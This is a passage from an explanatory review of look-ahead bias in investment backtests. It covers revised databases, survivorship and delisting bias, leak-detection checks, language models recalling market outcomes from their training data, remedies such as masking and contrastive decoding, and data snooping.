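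A method chosen in 2020 and applied to returns from 1995 reflects decisions by people who knew what happened in between. For data starting in 1993, updates to the library raised the value factor's monthly Sharpe ratio by 0.010, a large increase given that the ratio for 1993–2021 is 0.037. With the fixed program, the ratio fell by 0.003. Akey and colleagues note that Dimensional Fund Advisors, an investment firm long associated with value strategies, has produced the factors since 2003. They do not show that anyone changed the methods to improve the results, and their tests found no consistent difference in quality between older and newer copies.

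Using a different copy of the data can change how well a real investor appears to have performed. When Akey and colleagues switched from the 2010 copy to the 2022 copy, more than half of the yearly alphas of actively managed funds changed by over one percentage point. A forecaster's reported alpha of 1% a year might therefore be due to the date the data were downloaded.

### Databases that lose and rewrite records

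Some changes are mistakes. Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston (2009), in *Rewriting History*, compared seven downloads, made between 2000 and 2007, of I/B/E/S, a database of stock analysts' recommendations. Between 1.6% and 21.7% of the records differed from one download to the next, even though both should have contained the same history up to the date of the earlier one.

Ljungqvist and colleagues counted four kinds of change across the downloads:

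| Change to the historical record | Number |
|---|---|
| Recommendation deleted | 131,413 |
| Recommendation added | 74,214 |
| Analyst's name removed | 23,838 |
| Recommendation altered, for example from "buy" to "hold" | 15,828 |

Many deletions came from a table that translated each broker's wording into a common five-point scale. When a broker began to write "mkt. performer" in place of "market perform", a clerk might overwrite the old entry, leaving the system unable to translate any of the broker's earlier recommendations. In September 2001, one broker lost all 1,716 of its "market perform" ratings this way. A clean-up in November 2002 restored them, apparently without notice to subscribers.

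The altered recommendations arose when some brokers adopted a new rating scale and asked the vendor to convert their old ratings as well. A backtest could then use a "hold" rating for a day when investors had seen "buy".

These errors made some backtest results look better and others look worse. Ljungqvist and colleagues used a corrected 2007 version as their standard, after undoing the conversions that brokers had requested. Compared with that version, the 2004 download understated the average rise in share prices over the three days around an upgrade, showing 2.30% instead of 3.02%. Another strategy bought the shares whose average rating had improved most and sold short those whose rating had worsened most. For January 2001 to July 2002, the 2002 download overstated its return by 6.2 basis points a day, or 15.6% a year.

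An old download preserves what the database held on that day, including any mistakes. Its contents may differ from the recommendations investors saw when analysts issued them, so it is not necessarily point-in-time data. Ljungqvist and colleagues advise researchers not to reuse old downloads of I/B/E/S, because the vendor corrected many of the errors after their investigation.

Basic return data also change. In 2022 the Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP), which supplies the share returns used in much US research, released a new version of its database. According to *Rewriting CRSP History* (2026), differences between the old and new versions, including when dividends are treated as reinvested, lead to systematic differences in studies of monthly returns.

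### Stock lists drawn up with hindsight

A backtest can have correct prices, news and accounts for every company and still contain the wrong companies. Wang used the same 56 companies, all among the largest in the US in 2026, for all three test periods. The table compares the return from holding equal amounts of all 56 with that of an S&P 500 index fund.

| Period | All 56 companies | Index fund |
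|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +40.1% | +17.2% |
| 2022 | −12.4% | −18.6% |
| January–November 2026 | +11.4% | +12.1% |

An investor in January 2020 could not have known to buy the stocks on this list, because nobody knew which companies would be among the largest six years later. A strategy that picked stocks from it at random would have had a good chance of beating the index fund in 2020. The gap is only an approximate measure of hindsight, because an equal-weighted portfolio can differ from the index for other reasons. But the gap shrinks as the test period gets closer to the date of the list and disappears in 2026, as expected if hindsight were the main cause.

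The list that the trading agents chose from can make them look skilled. Over the 20 trading days after a decision, the shares they bought beat the index fund by 1.01% on average, but the shares they sold also beat it, by 0.94%. Comparing an agent's choices with other shares from the same list, as Wang does, removes most of this advantage.

The analyst's rule covers 500 large companies. If she picks them in December 2026 and tests the rule on 2013, her list includes firms that were small in 2013 and later grew large. It also leaves out firms that were large in 2013 and later collapsed. She needs the list as it stood at the end of each month in the test.

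Survivorship bias, which means leaving out companies that failed or shrank, can be built into a database from the start. Standard & Poor's created Compustat, the main database of US company accounts, in 1962 and added accounts going back to 1947, but only for some of the companies that had survived. Researchers still do not always address this bias. *Agentic Trading* reviews 80 tests of trading systems, of which 48 report a control for survivorship.

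Even a database that includes failed companies may lack their final losses. When an exchange delists a share, or removes it from trading, the share may be worth far less than its last quoted price. Shumway (1997), in *The Delisting Bias in CRSP Data*, found that delistings for bankruptcy and other negative reasons were generally surprises. The CRSP database lacked the correct final return for most shares delisted for such reasons since 1962. Shumway used off-exchange prices to show that the missing losses were large.

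Suppose a portfolio is split equally by value among the stocks of 20 small companies. In one month, 19 of the stocks return 1% each, and the last is delisted and loses 55%. The portfolio's return is −1.8%. If the database has no final return for the delisted stock and the backtest skips it, the calculated return is +1%.

Researchers usually fill such gaps with an estimate. SAFE's *Data Description CRSP Shumway* (2025), a guide from a finance research institute in Frankfurt, uses a loss of 30% for stocks on the New York and American stock exchanges and 55% for those on Nasdaq. The Nasdaq figure comes from Shumway and Warther's *The Delisting Bias in CRSP's Nasdaq Data* (1999). Earlier research had found that small companies on Nasdaq earned higher returns than large ones, but Shumway and Warther found no evidence of this advantage after correcting the missing returns.

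Leaving failed companies out of the data can also make a good strategy look worse. Beaver, McNichols and Price (2007), in *Delisting returns and their effect on accounting-based market anomalies*, found that including delisted companies raised the returns of strategies based on earnings, cash flow and accounting value relative to price. Including them lowered the return of a strategy based on accruals, or profits not yet received in cash. Delistings are most common among companies with the lowest values of each measure. The first three strategies bet against those companies and gain when they fail, while the accruals strategy buys them.

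### Replaying a backtest with a random future

A researcher can test for leaks without knowing where they are. If a backtest uses only past information, changing later data should not affect the inputs to earlier decisions. Wang automates this test by picking a cut day, replacing every later price and headline with a random one, and replaying the agent's recorded decisions. The agent's inputs up to the cut must stay identical, character for character. If any differ, information from after the cut has reached an earlier decision.

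To test the check, Wang planted four kinds of leak in the backtest program. He tried each on four recorded runs from each of the three periods, for 48 cases in total. At first he placed the cuts 30%, 55% and 80% of the way through each period. He then moved each cut to the nearest day when the agent made a decision.

| Planted leak | Caught with fixed cuts | Caught with cuts on decision days |
|---|---|---|
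| Evening headlines shown at that day's close | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Next day's return added to the inputs | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Headline times read four hours early | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| One headline in 20 dated three days early | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

All 12 misses were in 2026, when none of the three fixed cuts fell on a decision day. The agents decided only at every fifth close. Suppose an agent decides at Tuesday's close and the leak gives it that evening's headlines. If the cut is at Thursday's close, the replay leaves those headlines unchanged, so the agent's inputs stay the same and the check misses the leak. If the cut is at Tuesday's close, the replay randomizes those headlines, so the agent's inputs change and the check detects the leak. The three-day leak was easier to catch because it could add headlines from after Thursday's cut to Tuesday's inputs.

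With cuts on decision days, the check also raised no false alarms in 24 replays of the unaltered program. Moving the cuts takes little computation because the replay reuses recorded decisions instead of querying the language model again.

The check relies on the dates in the data files. If a file lists the restated profit of $1.60 under February 2022, cutting the data off in March 2022 leaves that figure in place, and the replay doesn't reveal the error. A stock list drawn up with hindsight also passes, because it is the same in every replay. The check compares only the inputs, so it cannot detect information that a language model retained from its training.

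### Why no method can clear every backtest

A replay tests a few cut days and a few random futures. Fonseca defines the condition that a backtest would have to meet for all of them. Take a decision time t and two versions of the data, I and I′. They agree on everything available by t, but may differ in any way afterwards. If D(t, I) is the decision that the program makes at t with data I, the program is free of look-ahead when

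D(t, I) = D(t, I′)

for every decision time and every such pair of data sets. Fonseca took the idea from computer security, where a program is safe if its public output stays the same whatever the secret data are. Here the future takes the place of the secret data.

No number of replays with different future data can prove that a backtest uses no future information, because there are always other futures to try. Fonseca proves that no program can determine this for every possible backtest by examining its code, if a backtest may use the values in its data to calculate when other data become available.

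Fonseca's proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result that no method can determine for every computer program whether it will eventually stop. Fonseca describes a backtest that runs another program one step per day. While that program is running, the backtest uses none of tomorrow's data. On the day the program stops, the backtest labels a piece of tomorrow's data as available today and uses it. The backtest therefore has a leak exactly if the other program eventually stops. A method that could always tell whether a backtest is leak-free could also tell whether any program eventually stops, which Turing showed is impossible.

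A long enough search will find any leak that exists, because one date and one pair of data sets are enough to prove it. The search may never end if there is no leak, so a replay that finds none is some evidence that a backtest is sound but does not prove it.

The problem is unsolvable when availability dates can depend on other data, such as the share price, but ordinary backtests do not need such dates. A company's filing date, for example, comes from the data source. For backtests in which all availability dates are fixed this way, Fonseca built a checker that determines, without running the backtest, whether it uses future information. The checker finds the latest availability date of anything that can influence a decision. If a forecast for 31 January combines that day's closing price with a profit published on 10 February, the latest date is 10 February, so the checker rejects the forecast.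 It still rejects the forecast if the profit is relabelled as January data, because it tracks the original date.

Fonseca compared the checker with two testing methods on 53 small programs, 33 of which had leaks. One method, much like Wang's check, changed future data and looked for changed decisions. It missed 18 of the leaks. The other compared results across shifted stretches of data and missed all 33. The checker missed none, but it also rejected 15 of the 20 clean programs. Those 15 read a future value and then cancelled or ignored it, for example by subtracting it from itself, which few real backtests would do. Fonseca designed the programs to be difficult, so these counts do not measure how often each method would fail in practice.

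He also tried the checker on strategies that used real market data. It rejected all five versions with leaks, including one that used a stock list limited to survivors, and accepted the four clean ones. Changing the future data exposed only four of the five leaks. This test missed a leak involving weekly data releases because the strategy's decisions didn't change on any of the sampled dates, much as Wang's fixed cuts had missed one-day leaks.

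The checker still relies on the availability dates it receives. If a vendor lists 31 December as the availability date of a profit figure that the company published in February, the checker will miss the error. The analyst can test her vendor from now on by saving a copy of the data each month and later comparing it with the history the vendor supplies for that month.

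## Language models that already know what happened

On 28 July 2020, the photography company Kodak announced a US government loan of $765 million to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. Its share price rose about 318% the next day. Gao, Jiang and Yan later gave Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, only Kodak's name, its ticker (the share's trading code) and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the share had gone up or down. The model put a probability of about 0.9999 on "up" (*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*).

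Llama-3.3-70B has a training cutoff of December 2023, so its training text almost certainly includes articles about the jump in Kodak's share price in July 2020. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word in such texts well. If many articles mention the jump together with Kodak's name and the date, the model becomes likely to predict a price rise when a prompt contains that name and date.

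Suppose a researcher running a backtest gives the model the original headline about the loan and asks whether the news is good for the share. The headline has the right timestamp, and the simulated order goes through at the next available price, so a check for timestamp errors finds none. The model may still answer "good" because it was trained on articles written after the jump. Correcting the input data can't solve this, because the outcome is in the model's parameters.

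*DatedGPT* (Yan and Tang) describes an early example from Sarkar and Vafa (2024), who gave a language model transcripts of companies' 2019 earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with analysts, and asked it to predict the companies' risks for 2020. "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of its answers, although the term did not exist in 2019. "Supply chain" also appeared significantly more often in its answers for 2020 than in those for 2019. A researcher would immediately see that the COVID-19 answers relied on later knowledge, but could easily mistake the supply chain answers for real predictions.

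### Measuring recall

To measure how much a model can recall, Gao and colleagues send it a query without any news or prices. It asks whether a company's share closed higher or lower on a certain date than on the previous trading day, and allows only the answers "up", "down" and "unknown". Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The researchers read off the probabilities of the three answers and calculate what they call the Lookahead Propensity:

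LAP = P(up) + P(down)

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.55 to "up", 0.05 to "down" and 0.40 to "unknown", the LAP is 0.60. A value near 1 means the model puts almost all its probability on "up" or "down", though its answer may be wrong. A companion measure, P(up) − P(down), gives the direction and is 0.50 here.

Gao and colleagues collected 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 US companies from 2012 to 2023, and asked Llama-3.3-70B about each company's stock on the following trading day. The model put almost all the probability on "unknown" in about 42% of cases, while the lookahead propensity (LAP) was at least 0.95 in about 23%. The yearly average LAP peaked at 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic brought heavy news coverage of the stock market. For 2024, after the training cutoff, LAP was below 0.0001 in all 7,806 queries.

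A model could also give a definite answer by guessing, so the researchers checked whether the direction it predicted was related to the actual returns. An increase of 1 in P(up) − P(down) was associated with a next-day return 0.26 percentage points higher. The difference was 0.31 percentage points in the half of the cases with the higher LAP, and there was no significant relation in the other half. The regression gives every company and every date its own average return, so the results don't reflect information about whether a company generally did well or whether the whole market fell on a given day.

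Kodak is an extreme case. A one-standard-deviation increase in the direction measure was associated with a return only 0.13 percentage points higher, about 3% of the standard deviation of daily returns. Llama-3.3-70B recalls a few dramatic days almost perfectly, but most days poorly or not at all.

### Whether recall reaches the forecast

A model may have stored an outcome without using it when it rates a headline. Gao and colleagues describe the possible leak with a formula:

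forecast = μ + γLε

Here μ is the return that the news justifies, and ε is the surprise, the part of the actual return that nobody could have predicted. L and γ both range from 0 to 1. L measures how much of the outcome the model has absorbed, and γ measures how much of this knowledge enters the forecast.

For example, suppose the news justifies a return of 1% and the share returns 5%, so the surprise is 4 points. With L = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, the forecast is 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 4 = 2.6%. The error falls from 4 points to 2.4, even though the model is no better at predicting returns from the news. A forecast without this leak is uncorrelated with the surprise, a condition that Gao and colleagues take from Sarkar and Vafa.

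Nobody can observe γ directly, so the researchers look for its effect in a regression:

r = β₁F + β₂LAP + β₃(F × LAP) + e

The next-day return is r, and F is the model's rating of the headline: +1 for good, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad. The error term e is the part of the return the regression doesn't explain. A rating one step higher goes with a return that is β₁ + β₃ × LAP higher. If the model uses only the headline, its ratings should predict returns about equally well whether or not it can recall the outcome, and β₃ should be close to zero. If recall affects the ratings, they should predict returns better when LAP is high, and β₃ should be positive.

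| Cases from 2012–2023 | Extra next-day return for each step in the rating |
|---|---|
| All cases, ignoring LAP | 0.21 points |
| Estimate for LAP = 0 | 0.14 points |
| Estimate for LAP = 1 | 0.30 points |

The ratings were about twice as informative when the model was certain it knew the outcome. A rise of one standard deviation in LAP added 0.067 points, or 32% of the average effect. The model's confidence in its rating doesn't explain this, since β₃ hardly changed when the researchers controlled for confidence.

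They repeated the test with transcripts of earnings calls, asking the model to predict companies' investment spending two quarters later. The same rise of one standard deviation added only 12%. The LAP was below 0.2 in 96% of these cases, probably because few articles describe how a company's investment changed from one quarter to the next. How much recall distorts a test therefore depends on what the model is forecasting.

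Gao and colleagues then ran the headline regression on 2024, after the cutoff, and β₃ was no longer significant. They treat this as confirmation that recall caused the earlier result. But LAP was practically zero for every headline in 2024, so the regression had almost no variation from which to estimate β₃. β₃ would probably have been insignificant even if the earlier result had another cause. One possible cause is that LAP is highest for days with big price moves, when a correct rating earns more. The better evidence for recall is that the query without any news predicted returns before the cutoff, and that LAP fell to almost zero right after it.

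The ratings still predicted returns in 2024. Each one-step increase in the rating was associated with a next-day return 0.44 points higher, about twice the figure for the earlier years. Llama-3.3-70B can therefore extract useful information from headlines whose outcomes were not in its training data, and a positive β₃ is not a reason to dismiss all of its output.

A β₃ of zero would not rule out recall either. The proof behind the test assumes that the link between forecasts and returns does not weaken as LAP rises. In the formula, a model with complete recall (γ = L = 1) would forecast every return exactly, so a forecast one point higher would go with a return one point higher, just as it would without any recall. The regression could therefore miss a model that repeats outcomes almost perfectly.

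### A model that recalls 2022 but trades no better

Wang also asked language models, without giving them any data, how a named share had moved over a given 20-day period. He then calculated the rank correlation between their answers and the actual moves.

| Model | Rank correlation for 2022 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.69 | 0.51 to 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.52 | 0.26 to 0.72 |
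| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | −0.09 to 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.06 | not stated |

GPT-5.6 Luna named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always choosing the more common direction. For periods after its training cutoff, its correlation fell to 0.25, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.55, which includes zero and is therefore compatible with no recall.

Wang then tested whether this knowledge helped. GPT-5.6 Luna forecast the next 20 days from the same data twice, once with the real names and once without. The score was the probability that a share that rose had a higher forecast than one that fell, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect result would be 1. Adding the names lowered the score by 0.047.

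He also compared 43 pairs of simulated trading runs that differed only in whether the agent saw real names and dates. The runs with real names earned 1.3 percentage points more on average, but their agents also held more shares and their portfolios moved more closely with the market in 38 of the 43 pairs. Significant alphas were no more common in the runs with real names than in those without.

These results seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, but the tasks were different. Gao's model rated one headline about one company, and many later articles about the price reaction open with similar text. Wang's agents received tables of indicators for 56 shares and chose a portfolio for the coming week, a task that few articles resemble. A test of recall therefore shows only that a backtest could be contaminated, and researchers have to measure separately whether recall changes the forecasts.

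### Telling the model to ignore the future

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked a language model for past values of economic and financial variables. Benhenda (2026) reports in *Look-Ahead-Bench* that GPT-4o reproduced closing values of the S&P 500 index with an error of less than 1% for dates within its training period, but that its errors became very large for dates after the cutoff. The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to use knowledge from after a given historical date, but Gao and colleagues report that such instructions did not prevent this recall, and neither did masking.

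Telling a model to ignore everything after a given date does not remove that information from its parameters. The model may also be unable to comply, because it has no list of which associations come from texts written after that date. If articles about July 2020 have strengthened a link between Kodak and good news, the model can appear to follow the instruction and still rate the Kodak headline more highly than it otherwise would.

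### Masking names and dates

If a model recalls outcomes by name and date, a researcher can hide both, but this is harder for news than for prices. Replacing the name in the Kodak headline gives "Company 1 triples on loan to make Covid-19 drug ingredients", which still identifies the event. Removing "Covid-19" and the loan too would leave little information for a forecast. Benhenda credits Sarkar and Vafa with showing that models can recognize companies from such clues even when names are hidden.

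Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty in *From Knowing to Doing* by using only price and volume data. Their test, KTD-Fin, lets language models trade the 300 large Chinese shares in the CSI300 index. The team includes staff and interns of the AI company Stepfun, and the main test model is Stepfun's Step-3.5-Flash, so the company has a commercial interest in the results.

KTD-Fin can hide the tickers, the dates or both. With both hidden, a share becomes "asset_0006" and a date becomes a day number. When the model requests data on asset_0006, a program looks up the real share and replaces all names and dates in the reply. Each share keeps its alias for a whole run and gets a new one in the next run.

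When given real tickers, Step-3.5-Flash justified one purchase by calling Kweichow Moutai a "liquor leader", although the data did not mention what any company sells. When aliases replaced the tickers, it gave only reasons such as high recent returns and low volatility. In another version of the test, the model received a list of shares without prices. It still traded when the list used real tickers, with a median loss of 0.16%, but held only cash when the list used aliases.

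To test the masking, Zhu and colleagues gave ten language models 200 masked cases each and asked them to identify the share and the date. The best result for naming the right share on the first guess was 3.0%, compared with 0.3% for random guessing among 300 shares. With five guesses, the best result was 10.2%, compared with about 1.7% by chance. No model got both the share (within five guesses) and the date (within seven trading days) right in more than 1.5% of cases.

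Zhu and colleagues conclude that the masking effectively keeps the models from using what they know. The models rarely identified both the share and the date, which supports this conclusion, since recalling a particular outcome usually requires both. But the best models identified shares several times more often than chance. A trading agent also follows the same alias for months, so it may see much more of a share's price history than the models in this test, which received the data for one decision.

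Masking also removes knowledge that an investor could properly have used, such as the fact, well known to traders of Chinese shares in 2024, that Kweichow Moutai sells liquor. When Zhu and colleagues hid names and dates in ten periods of about two months each, the median return of Step-3.5-Flash rose by 0.3 percentage points, while those of three models from other companies fell by between 1.0 and 1.3 points. The falls could reflect the loss of recalled outcomes, of background knowledge, or of both.

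A model's background information about a company can also make its forecasts worse. Glasserman and Lin (2023) studied return predictions based on a GPT model's ratings of headlines. According to Benhenda, hiding the company's name could improve the results, because general information about the company interferes with how the model rates the news. For example, if a headline reports that a famous and successful company has lost a major customer, a model may rate the news too highly because most of its training data about the company is positive. The difference between results with and without names therefore combines at least two effects, which can cancel out.

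### Where the masked returns came from

A masked test can still reward a model that has no skill in choosing shares. Zhu and colleagues therefore split each day's portfolio return into three parts. They first explain the return of every share i on day t:

rᵢ = f + Σ xᵢₖλₖ + εᵢ

The common return f is the same for all shares. Each xᵢₖ measures how strongly share i has style k, such as high volatility or strong recent returns, using information from before that day. λₖ is the return to that style on the day, and εᵢ is the remaining return, which is specific to the share. For example, if the common return is 0.5%, a share's styles add 0.3 percentage points and the share returns 0.6%, its specific return is −0.2%. Weighting these parts by the model's holdings shows how much of the portfolio's return came from the market, styles and share selection.

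The table shows the totals for four of the ten models from January 2024 to April 2026, with names and dates hidden.

| Model | Total return | From selection | From styles | From the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +70.3% | −0.7% | +29.2% | +41.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +51.8% | +0.2% | +16.6% | +35.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +33.3% | −13.7% | +17.5% | +29.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −23.7% | −77.8% | +22.0% | +32.1% |

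Share selection reduced the return for nine of the ten models. Qwen3.6-Plus made far more money than Claude Opus 4.7, but the difference came from the market and from investment styles. If the returns had not been split into market, style and selection, Qwen3.6-Plus's 70% return would look like evidence that a language model can pick shares without recalling their names. Stepfun's own model ranked fifth of ten on selection, so the results do not especially favor the company.

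### Subtracting what the model recalls

Li, Wang and Ma propose another remedy, FinCAD, in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*. It leaves names and dates in place and tries to cancel the recalled information while the model writes its answer. The model runs twice for every word. One run has the full prompt with the financial data, and the other has only the share, the date, the task and an instruction designed to bring out what the model recalls. Each run produces a score for every possible next word. FinCAD combines them:

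adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from recall

In this formula, α is the strength of the correction and is unrelated to investment alpha. Suppose the run with data gives "buy" a score of 2.0 and "hold" 1.5, while the run without data gives "buy" 3.0 and "hold" 1.0. With α = 0.5, the adjusted score is 1.5 for "buy" and 1.75 for "hold". If these were the only two options, the probability of "buy" would fall from 62% to 44%.

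The researchers chose the instruction for the second run by testing different wordings on up to 200 examples of US shares from 2005 to 2015. They kept the wording that most often got the model to give the right direction from memory. For three of the five models they describe, this was the plain instruction they started with.

FinCAD sets α separately for each share and date. It has the model complete a sentence such as "After 1 March 2018, Nvidia stock went" and measures how confident the model is in "up" or "down". It then compares that confidence with the model's average for the same share on 12 dates from 2006 to 2015. If the model is no more confident than usual, α is zero. The correction is also weaker when the model is about equally confident on all dates, because this suggests a general opinion of the company rather than knowledge of what happened on a particular date.

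Li and colleagues tested FinCAD in backtests that started with $100,000 and traded one share. The table shows four of the results, in thousands of dollars. The first period is before the models' training cutoffs and the second is after.

| Model and share | 2010–2020, ordinary | 2010–2020, FinCAD | 2025, ordinary | 2025, FinCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, Nvidia | 1,089 | 237 | 128 | 128 |
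| Qwen2.5-14B, Microsoft | 652 | 255 | 100 | 108 |
| Phi-4-14B, Nvidia | 1,300 | 813 | 109 | 109 |
| Phi-4-14B, Microsoft | 548 | 554 | 112 | 112 |

In the earlier period, FinCAD lowered the final value across five well-known shares by an average of 45% for Qwen2.5-14B and 19% for Phi-4-14B. This would happen if recall had inflated the returns. But an investor who simply held Nvidia shares would have ended with $1,379,000, more than either model earned even without FinCAD. The lower values could also mean that FinCAD made the models trade badly. For Llama-3.1-8B, FinCAD raised the average final value by about 27%, mostly because of one result for Apple.

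For Phi-4-14B, α was zero every day in 2025, so FinCAD was switched off and the unchanged results for that year do not settle the question. General tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming with a fixed α provide more useful evidence. The average score of the five models changed by between +2.2 and −4.3 percentage points. The largest single loss was 21.3 points, for DeepSeek-7B on school mathematics.

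Li and colleagues also tested whether FinCAD makes a backtest better at ranking models. If a backtest on 2010–2020 measures skill, the models that do well in it should also do well in 2025. They ranked 11 models by the Sharpe ratio each achieved with a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The table gives the average correlation between the two periods' rankings across all possible groups of seven models.

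| Backtest on 2010–2020 | Rank correlation with 2025 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.78 |
| Names and tickers replaced | 0.55 |
| Stronger instruction not to use later knowledge | 0.48 |
| FinCAD | 0.85 |

FinCAD did best, but its lead over the ordinary prompt was small, and FinCAD no longer improved the correlation when Qwen2.5-14B was excluded. The comparison also used only one run per model in each setting and one year of later returns. Masking and instructions did poorly, which suggests that these remedies can change a model's behaviour without making the backtest fairer. However, this version of masking left the dates visible, so it did not test KTD-Fin's full masking.

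FinCAD roughly doubles the computing work for each word, and the test of 11 models took several thousand hours of processor time. FinCAD also needs access to a model's internal scores, which many commercial providers do not offer in full. The researchers have tested it only on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They had the models pick words partly at random, because many trading decisions stayed the same when the models always picked the most likely word.

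*A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (Merchant and Levy, 2025) uses two small helper models instead of a recall prompt. One is trained on text that the large model should forget, such as news from after 2010, and the other on text that it may keep. The difference between the helpers' scores is then used to adjust the large model's score for each word. In one experiment, this made Google's Gemma 3 much less likely to reproduce company takeovers from its training text, with almost no loss on a general knowledge test. But the helpers must predict the same answer format as the large model. If one of them predicts a ticker after "1." and the large model is about to write a company name, the adjustment may be meaningless. A ten-year backtest would also need new helpers each time the boundary between past and future moves forward.

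### Models trained only on older text

The most direct solution is to use a model whose training text ends before the test period begins. Yan and Tang trained 12 such models, called DatedGPT, from scratch on yearly snapshots of the web, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each model has 1.3 billion parameters, while Llama-3.3-70B has more than 50 times as many.

The year of the snapshot affects what the models produce. The 2020 version gave "Joe Biden" a probability of 0.38 when completing a sentence about the winner of the 2020 US presidential election, and gave "Covid" a probability of 0.26 as a top concern for the US economy in 2020. To test forecasts for March 2020, a researcher would therefore have to use the 2019 version. For forecasts in December 2020, that version would lack almost a year of news that investors had read.

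The versions also differ in ability. On three tests of common sense and school science, the 2013 model answered an average of 50.6% of the questions correctly, and the 2024 model answered 54.8%. These tests do not measure skill at forecasting returns, but if a strategy did better in 2024 than in 2013, the reason might be a better model rather than a more predictable market.

Gao and colleagues mention a larger model of this kind by Kelly, Malamud and others (2026), which has 4 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion words and word fragments in order of date. It is still small compared with the models that investors would use today, so a backtest with it avoids recall but does not show how a larger model would have performed.

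The company PiT-Inference sells models called Pitinf that it says contain no knowledge from after January 2020. The largest has more than 500 billion parameters. Benhenda compared them with ordinary models by letting each trade five large technology shares in two six-month periods. The table shows each strategy's return minus the return from holding the five shares, in percentage points.

| Strategy | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
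|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying the shares with the weakest recent returns | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random trading | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

Benhenda attributes the falls for Llama and DeepSeek to their inability to recall events after their cutoffs. But random trading, which involves no recall, also fell by 10 points. Swings this large are unsurprising with five shares and two short periods. DeepSeek 3.2 has a stated cutoff of July 2024, so its training data may even have included some information about the second period. Pitinf's steady results fit the company's description of its models, but they are weak evidence for it, and PiT-Inference has a commercial interest in the comparison. Customers could test the claim more directly by asking the models what happened on dates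 after January 2020.

### Testing only after the cutoff

Researchers need none of these remedies if they test a model only on dates after its training cutoff. In StockBench, which Wang describes, language models trade over several months after their cutoffs, using daily prices, company data and news. Researchers can repeat the test, unlike a live one, and the model keeps its full knowledge of companies and events up to the cutoff.

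Avoiding data the model already knows leaves only a short test period. In Wang's runs, which lasted about a year, the standard error of a strategy's alpha was typically 7.2 percentage points a year, so an alpha had to be about 14% a year before the researcher could distinguish it from luck. In a four-month test, the standard error would be about 12.5 points, and the alpha would have to be around 25% a year. Very few investors achieve that, so such a test would usually fail to detect a worthwhile strategy.

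In Wang's tests, two runs of the same model over the same period, but with different random choices, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. Repeating the runs reduces this noise but does not lengthen the test period, so the results still depend on the same few months of news and prices.

Newer models make the problem worse because their training data can cover more of the test period. Claude Haiku 5.5 has a training cutoff of June 2026, so less than half of Wang's test period, January to November 2026, came after it. A fair comparison with an older model has to exclude the months up to that cutoff for both models. If developers release a model with a later cutoff every few months, researchers may never collect a long post-cutoff record for any model while people still use it.

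Short forecasts about many companies suffer less from this. Gao and colleagues needed only one year of data after the cutoff to find a clear relation between headline ratings and next-day returns, because they had more than 7,500 headlines. The analyst with the monthly rule has 5,500 forecasts, but they cover only the 11 months from January to November 2026. Shares tend to rise and fall together within a month, so these forecasts provide much less evidence than 5,500 independent outcomes would.

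She can use the earlier years to look for signs of recall. Her held-out test covers 500 companies over the 60 months from 2021 to 2025, so asking the model to recall each monthly return would take 30,000 queries. If the news score predicted returns only where the model gave an outcome, she would have good reason to distrust the score. If the score worked equally well where the model answered "unknown", recall would be a less likely explanation.

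## Choosing the best of many models on the same history

A backtest can give a misleading score even if it uses only data that investors had at the time. Suppose an analyst tests 100 unrelated rules on the 60 months from 2021 to 2025, and none of them can forecast. Some will still make money by luck. If she keeps the rule with the highest score, she keeps the luckiest one, and there is no reason to expect that luck to continue. Using the same data repeatedly to choose a model is called data snooping, and it means that the best result owes part of its score to luck.

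### How good the best worthless strategy looks

A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of zero will hardly ever show exactly zero. Measured over y years, its yearly Sharpe ratio varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y, or 0.45 for five years. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximate formula for the expected best result among N independent strategies of this kind:

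expected best = (1/√y) × [(1 − c) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + c Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

Here e is about 2.718 and c is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577. Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For 100 strategies, the first Z⁻¹ is 2.33, a level that one such variable in 100 exceeds. The second is 2.68, which one in 272 exceeds. The formula takes a weighted average of the two:

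0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53

Dividing by √5 gives about 1.13, the yearly Sharpe ratio the analyst should expect from the best of her 100 worthless rules. That is roughly three times the ratio for US shares in Campbell and Thompson's data.

| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best, 1 year of data | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
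| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 0.73 |

The first 100 attempts raise the expected best Sharpe ratio over five years from 0 to 1.13, and the next 900 add only 0.33. Bailey and colleagues also use the formula to calculate how much data a search requires. A researcher who tries 45 independent, worthless strategies on five years of data should expect the best one to show a Sharpe ratio of 1. With 100 strategies, keeping the expected best down to 1 requires 6.4 years of data.

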